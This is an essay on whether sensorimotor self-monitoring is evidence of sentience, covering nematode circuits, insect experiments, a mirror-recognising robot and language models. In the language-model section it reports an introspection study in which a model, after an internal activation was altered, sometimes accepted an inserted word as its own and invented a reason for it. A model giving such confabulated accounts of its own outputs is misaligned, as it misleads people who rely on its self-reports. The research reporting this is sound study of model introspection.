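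The worm has an efference copy, but this one does not seem to cancel anything. *A primer on corollary discharges* lists nematodes, along with crickets, as animals in which such signals mainly filter sensory input and inhibit reflexes. The signal to AIY appears to keep a movement going, so that the worm doesn't change course with every small fluctuation in temperature.

A different interneuron helps the worm steer with its head. *A Gate-and-Switch Model for Head Orientation Behaviors in Caenorhabditis elegans* describes how this single cell combines posture, sensation and movement to detect where a stimulus is stronger. Suppose, for example, that a smell has strength 5 when the worm bends its head left and 3 when it bends right. The two readings don't indicate a direction unless they are combined with the head's position. If the nervous system multiplies the left reading by +1 and the right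 one by −1 and adds the results, it gets 2, and the positive sign means that the smell is stronger on the left.

Such a circuit gets information from the worm's own movement. If an experimenter released a puff of the smell each time the head bent left, the circuit would wrongly respond as if the source were on that side. The worm meets the condition for bidirectional feedback because its actions change its input and its processing depends on what it is doing. But these two circuits don't show that the worm can distinguish the changes it causes from those it doesn't.

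Vallortigara expects animals with efference copies to be phenomenally conscious, which would seem to include this worm. A stricter reading of his theory requires a copy of the body's local reaction to a stimulus. Neither circuit clearly carries one, so the worm is a weaker candidate on that reading.

Klein and Barron exclude the worm. They accept that a well-fed worm responds less to food and that its drives inhibit one another, but they think these processes mostly run in parallel, without converting the worm's options into a common frame for comparison. They add that weighing drives in parallel amounts to a weighted sum, which can't solve the kind of problem faced by the foraging bee in their example.

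That last step does not follow, because drives that inhibit one another need not produce a weighted sum. If the stronger drive completely suppresses the weaker one, a tiny change in hunger can switch the worm from one behaviour to another. But their conclusion still holds in the earlier example of three flower patches. An animal that follows only its strongest drive would pick the patch with the most nectar or the one with the most pollen, never the mixed patch. Researchers could offer worms a similar choice. If a worm chose the compromise when it needed both resources, the case for excluding worms would be weaker, though the worm might be following a simple inherited rule.

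The worm's sensory processing depends on its own movement, which also poses a problem for Bennett and colleagues, who deny that nematodes have a first-order self. They could answer that the worm has two separate signals, not a single marker for all its actions, but the same doubt applies to insects such as the cricket.

### What bees, ants and wasps do with their bodies

Research on insects goes beyond efference copies. In *The exploration of consciousness in insects*, Lars Chittka and three colleagues review experiments on whether insects distinguish themselves from others. In one, bumblebees of a single species, which vary a lot in size, had to fly through a gap in a wall. Large bees avoided small gaps that small bees accepted. When a gap was about as wide as a bee's wingspan, the bee inspected it from several angles and then turned its body to avoid hitting the edges.

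The bee must relate the gap to its own size. It might have a model of its body, or it might have learned from past collisions which gaps to avoid. Either would count as using the relation between acting and sensing, especially since the bee moves to judge the gap, but it wouldn't need to think of the body as its own in either case.

*Cataglyphis bicolor* ants rescue trapped nestmates. Researchers tied an ant down with a nylon thread round its waist and partly buried it. The rescuers cleared material only from above the buried parts of its body. They bit hard at the thread but pulled gently on the ant's legs. When several rescuers work together, each ant also has to avoid confusing its own legs with those of the others.

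An animal could solve that last problem through touch, without any idea of a self. An ant that bites its own leg feels the bite in both its jaws and its leg, but if it bites another ant's leg, it feels the bite only in its jaws. Nagarjuna and Karnam (2026), in *The Sensation Modulating Network*, make a similar point about movement. When one part of a body acts on another, the body has access to the motor signals for both parts, but it has no such access to an outside object. They conclude that the difference between self and world can lie in the animal's wiring, so the animal never has to apply it as a category. They don't claim that this wiring produces experience.

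The mirror test tests for something closer to self-recognition. An experimenter marks an animal where it can see the mark only in a mirror, then watches whether it touches the mark on its own body. The paper wasp *Polistes metricus* is a good candidate because these wasps recognise one another by their faces. Wasps with visible marks painted on their faces explored and touched the mirror more than wasps with transparent paint did, but they did not direct their grooming at the mark. They may have taken the reflection for an unfamiliar wasp.

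Chittka and colleagues point out that no animal meets mirrors in nature and that some ants recognise individuals by smell, so failing the mirror test is weak evidence against self-recognition. They also suggest that an animal which explores a mirror and then stops treating the reflection as another animal may already have shown a form of self-recognition. But it may equally have taken the reflection for another animal and lost interest because it never did anything new. The mirror test mostly tests for a represented self, and an insect could fail it even if its efference copies worked perfectly.

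One experiment tested whether honeybees can judge their own uncertainty. The bees had to tell visual patterns apart, and received sugar for correct choices and bitter quinine for mistakes, but they could also leave without choosing. They left more often when the task was hard, which raised their success rate, and they transferred the habit to a new task. They may have registered how unsure they were, or learned which kinds of pattern tended to lead to quinine.

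None of these experiments tests valence. In a better test, researchers trained bumblebees to expect sugar water at a blue target but not at a green one, then showed them a turquoise one. Bees that had just received an unexpected drop of sugar flew to it more quickly, as if they were more optimistic, and the effect depended on dopamine. Behavior that looks emotional can be misleading, though. Many animals that have received repeated inescapable shocks stop trying to escape even when they can, which looks like despair, but cockroaches do the same after researchers have removed their heads.

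Each result could be explained without subjective experience, and Chittka and colleagues claim only that the results together make some subjective experience more probable. The optimism-like result is more relevant to sentience than the gap or mirror results, because a creature could know the size of its body without caring what happens to it.

### A stricter requirement for the fly

Key, Zalucki and Brown (2021) reach the opposite conclusion in *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience*. They argue that a brain experiences a stimulus only if it is aware of its own processing of that stimulus, and that this awareness needs two forward models, one above the other.

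Let S be the signal from an injury and R the response of the nerve pathway that processes it. The first model receives a copy of S and makes a prediction P₁ of what R will be. The second receives S together with information from the rest of the brain, and makes a prediction P₂ of what the first model will predict. Comparators then work out two errors,

E₁ = R − P₁ and E₂ = P₁ − P₂

which the models use to improve. Suppose the first model has learned that the response is twice the signal. For an injury signal of 4 it predicts 8. If inflamed tissue has made the pathway more sensitive and the response is 12, E₁ is 4 and the model has to change its rule. A stored list of signals and responses wouldn't qualify as a model, because it could not produce a prediction for a new signal.

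Unlike the forward models in the electric fish or the turning fly, these start from a copy of a sensory signal rather than a motor command. A brain could meet this requirement without commanding any movement, so the requirement isn't a stricter version of the sensorimotor condition. Key and colleagues cite the cerebellum as a region that has forward models for movement but is unnecessary for subjective awareness.

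Key and colleagues then look for the two models in the fruit fly's pathways for harmful stimuli. A larva bends and rolls like a corkscrew when it is burned or pierced, and circuits in its nerve cord can drive this response without the brain. In the mushroom body, dopamine neurons compare a harmful signal with the output of other cells, but Key and colleagues regard this as part of a circuit for learning associations, which does not monitor the whole pathway.

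In adult flies, another region, the fan-shaped body, responds to electric shocks. When researchers silenced some of the region's neurons, flies were less likely to avoid an electrified arm of a chamber, and stimulating the neurons was enough to cause avoidance. The region also helps flies avoid a smell that they associate with shock. Key and colleagues infer that the region's role is to control movement, because it contributes to avoidance even when there is no shock, and people who respond to a warning signal don't feel pain until the shock comes.

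People waiting for a shock may feel no pain but can still feel fear, which is unpleasant. So even if the argument rules out pain in this part of the fly's brain, it leaves open whether the fly feels anything bad. Similarly, Key and colleagues say that the dopamine neurons can't represent pain alone because they mix a signal of harm with information about smells, but the neurons could still represent a bad feeling that isn't specific to pain.

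The evidence for the requirement comes largely from human brains. Damage to the cortical regions that Key and colleagues associate with the two models disturbs people's experience of pain. This is evidence that people need those regions, but the regions do many things, and the two stacked models may not be why they matter. Key and colleagues also don't think the models are enough. They describe all three levels of processing as "preconscious" and don't define the later steps that would make a prediction conscious.

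Key and colleagues conclude in their abstract that fruit flies cannot feel pain. In the article they are more careful, and say they aren't trying to prove that insects have no experiences, only to show that nobody has enough evidence to reject the assumption that insects have none. Their disagreement with Chittka and colleagues is therefore partly about whether to start from that assumption. Someone who doesn't start from it can accept everything Key and colleagues report about the fly's wiring and remain undecided about whether flies feel pain.

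### Animals that stay in one place

A sessile animal can still change what it senses. A sponge pumps water and responds to the flow, and Jékely and colleagues count the current a filter feeder makes as an action with reafferent consequences. Such an animal meets a loose version of the condition, although Vallortigara expects no sensation in animals fixed in one place. A barnacle is harder to classify than a sponge because it swims freely as a larva and still kicks its legs to catch food after gluing itself down.

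Klein and Barron doubt that slime moulds or pea plants have anything like the phenomenal interface they describe. Thompson takes a wider view, but he bases it on how living things maintain themselves, so finding a feedback loop in a plant would do little to change his mind.

### Machines that model their own effects

The most widely cited checklist for machines, *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long and colleagues, 2023), takes its indicators from scientific theories of consciousness. One indicator, embodiment, is a version of the sensorimotor condition. A system has this indicator if it models how its outputs affect its inputs and uses this model in perception or control. The group returned to the method in 2025.

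A system needs no physical body to meet the indicator, so a character in a simulated world could qualify. Having a feedback loop is not enough, however, and a robot with arms and cameras could fail to qualify if it merely reacted to each image without modelling how its movements affected the next one. Because of the word "or", the clockwork camera also qualifies, even though it uses such a model only in perception. Noise-cancelling headphones seem to qualify too.

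Butlin, Long and colleagues offer the indicator as one piece of evidence among more than a dozen, not as a test of consciousness. They also assume, as a working hypothesis, that the right computations are enough for consciousness, so anyone who thinks consciousness needs living tissue will give the whole list of indicators less weight. In *Embodiment without Body*, Ma describes such functional indicators as neither sufficient nor necessary for phenomenal awareness.

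Ma makes a related distinction between functional and phenomenal body ownership. A machine has functional ownership if it can tell its body from its surroundings, attribute sensations to the right source and adapt when damaged. Phenomenal ownership is the feeling that the body is one's own. Ma mostly explains how engineers could build functional ownership, and accepts that getting from there to phenomenal ownership remains a major problem.

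### A robot in front of a mirror

Pablo Lanillos, Jordi Pages and Gordon Cheng (2020) built the functional kind of self-recognition into a humanoid robot, using an algorithm that ignores the robot's appearance. The robot first learns how its arm movements change what its camera and body sensors register. When it then sees something move, it compares the movement with its predictions and accumulates evidence about whether it is causing the movement.

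Suppose an image matches the robot's prediction 90% of the time when it is the robot's own reflection and 30% of the time when it shows someone else. Each match multiplies the odds that the robot is seeing itself by 0.9/0.3, or 3, and each mismatch multiplies them by 0.1/0.7, or 1/7. If the robot starts with even odds, four matches and one mismatch bring them to 81/7, or nearly 12 to 1.

In the trials, the robot recognised its movements in a mirror from different viewpoints and distinguished them from those of another robot and of a person. Prescott, Vogeley and Wykowska (2024), in *Understanding the Sense of Self through Robotics*, use the experiment to question the comparator account of agency. Matching a prediction was not enough, and the robot also needed a mechanism for checking whether events depended on its actions. For example, a robot that keeps still predicts no movement, and a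 motionless stranger fits that prediction as well as the robot's reflection does.

The robot plausibly has a registered source, because it learns to treat some movements as its own. That makes it more impressive than the headphones, whose designers decide in advance which sound counts as the headphones' own. But the robot's algorithm doesn't make it matter to the robot whether the moving arm is its own.

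Prescott and colleagues think robots could go much further. They treat the self as a cluster of subsystems that engineers can build and study separately, and argue that robots already have some of these subsystems. A robot with a camera views the world from a place that nothing else can occupy at the same time. It can learn a model of its body and predict the effects of its actions. Gallagher described an earlier robot of this sort, built by Jun Tani, as a possible case of a minimal self.

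Prescott and colleagues also note that most present robots have sensors for their joints but little sense of their internal state, because they have no digestion or breathing to regulate. Few have skin over the whole body, and artificial skin generally detects contact without anything like pain or comfort. Critics in the enactive tradition add that a robot doesn't maintain itself as an organism does. Prescott and colleagues accept that giving a robot a simulated need for energy would probably not satisfy these critics.

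The missing parts mostly concern valence. A robot with better predictions of its arm would better distinguish itself from others but be no closer to having anything at stake. Internal needs that shaped all its choices would bring it closer to what Merker or Klein and Barron require.

Some proposals for sentient machines don't require movement. *Engineering Sentience* (Demin, Webb and colleagues, 2025) defines sentience by the format of a system's sensory signals. The signals must be hard to ignore even when the system has evidence against them, just as two equal lines in a visual illusion still look unequal after a person has measured them. They must also reflect the system's own states and have a similarity structure, in which red, for example, is closer to pink than to blue. Moving to check a percept is only one of several ways such a system might learn to trust its signals. But the definition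 leaves out whether a state feels good or bad, so a machine could meet it without being sentient in the sense that matters for the argument.

### Words placed in a model's mouth

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so the model's output always returns to it unchanged. In the equation s = ba + e, this means b is 1 and e is usually 0.

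*What Can Deep Neural Networks Teach Us About Embodied Bounded Rationality* describes the efference copy theory of speech, in which a speaker's brain predicts what she should hear and adjusts her voice when the sound differs. A language model's words come back to it unchanged, so it has no such differences to correct. It also lacks an exact copy of its command. The network computes a probability for every possible token, and a separate step picks one, so the network has no record of the choice until the token comes back as input.

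A language model has to sort its own words from someone else's when another person writes words into its side of a conversation, because both arrive in the same form. The model might identify the inserted words because it would have been very unlikely to produce them, but anyone who ran a copy of the model on the same text could work that out. Noticing an odd word is therefore poor evidence that a model monitors itself.

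In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic designed an experiment that avoids this problem. Lindsey gave the model a sentence and asked it to reply with one word that came to mind. He then replaced its answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and asked whether it had meant to say that. Its usual reply was that the word was an accident.

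He then repeated the test, but before the answer appeared, he added a pattern representing bread to the model's internal activity. The model now accepted the word as its own much more often, and sometimes invented a reason for it. Adding a pattern for an unrelated word didn't have this effect. The visible text was the same in each case, so whether the model accepted the word must have depended partly on its earlier internal states.

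This resembles a comparator because the model seems to check the word against something like a record of what it was about to output. Falsifying that record makes the model report a word as its own when it did not generate it. This error is the reverse of a delusion of control, in which people disown movements they intended.

The ability is unreliable, however. In a related test, Lindsey inserted a pattern representing a concept and asked the model whether it noticed an unusual thought. Claude Opus 4.1, among the best models at this, detected and named the concept in only about 20% of trials, even with the pattern at the most effective strength and layer. It hardly ever reported an unusual thought when he had inserted nothing. These results are for models from 2025, and later ones may differ.

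Hahami, Jain and Sinha (2025) repeated the related test on a much smaller open model, Llama 3.1 8B, in *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source*. They also found a success rate of about 20%, but performance collapsed when they changed the wording or offered multiple-choice answers. The model was better at judging how strong the inserted pattern was. These results support the idea that models have some access to their internal states, but suggest that the access is narrow. They didn't repeat the experiment with the replaced word, which is the one that bears on telling self from other.

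Models that use tools have a wider feedback loop. An agent may edit a program, run its tests and read the results. If a test fails, the failure alone doesn't show whether the cause was the agent's edit or a colleague's simultaneous change to another file. The agent can run the tests before editing to get a baseline, much as an animal can learn from what it senses while it keeps still. Whether the agent does this depends on its training and instructions. Its record of its actions is often just more text, which someone else could alter.

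None of this is evidence of valence. A model may apologise for answering "bread" because it has learned that people apologise for odd answers. A system trained on human writing can reproduce the signs of feeling that the writing contains, which Birch calls the gaming problem. Demin and colleagues similarly argue that a model that correctly rates red as more like pink than blue has information about how people see colours, but not about any colours it sees itself.

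| Case | Does its action change its later input? | Has it learned to separate what it causes? | Evidence of valence |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | Yes | Not shown by these circuits | Weak: hunger changes its response to food |
| Bumblebee | Yes | Probably in part | Disputed: optimism-like choices |
| Sponge | Yes | Not shown | None |
| Mirror robot | Yes | Yes | None |
| Language model with tools | Yes | In part, unreliably | None that its training can't explain |

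### A filter or a piece of evidence

The first two columns of the table do not reliably predict the third. The mirror robot has the clearest learned distinction between self and other but shows no sign of valence. There is a stronger case that the bumblebee feels something, but that case has little to do with how it sorts its inputs.

Nearly everything that anyone has seriously proposed as sentient would meet the condition, as would many things that nobody has proposed. Engineers could also make a machine meet it by adding a motor and a few lines of code. A stricter condition could require that the distinction between self and non-self be learned, but this would include the robot and might exclude an animal that inherited its efference copies.

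The filter could also exclude beings that are sentient. A test for a working loop through the muscles would exclude a fully paralysed person, and a test for a history of movement would exclude an organoid or a machine whose experience, if it had any, arose in another way. Nobody has shown that such beings feel nothing, so a filter would exclude them by definition rather than on evidence, in the cases where a mistake matters most.

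The condition works better as one piece of evidence, and its absence is more informative than its presence. Suppose, as an illustrative guess, that 90% of sentient systems and 60% of non-sentient ones have, or once had, a sensorimotor loop. Finding that a system has or once had a loop would multiply its odds of sentience by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. Finding that it never had one would multiply them by 0.1/0.4, cutting them to a quarter without ruling sentience out.

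The size of that effect depends on how the loop arose. In an animal, a loop that corrects for self-motion often comes with needs, learning and a brain that weighs options, so finding the loop is a reason to look for the others. Engineers can build the loop into a machine without any of these. An investigator who treats the loop and Klein and Barron's common frame as separate evidence counts the same fact twice, because the frame already includes correction for self-motion.
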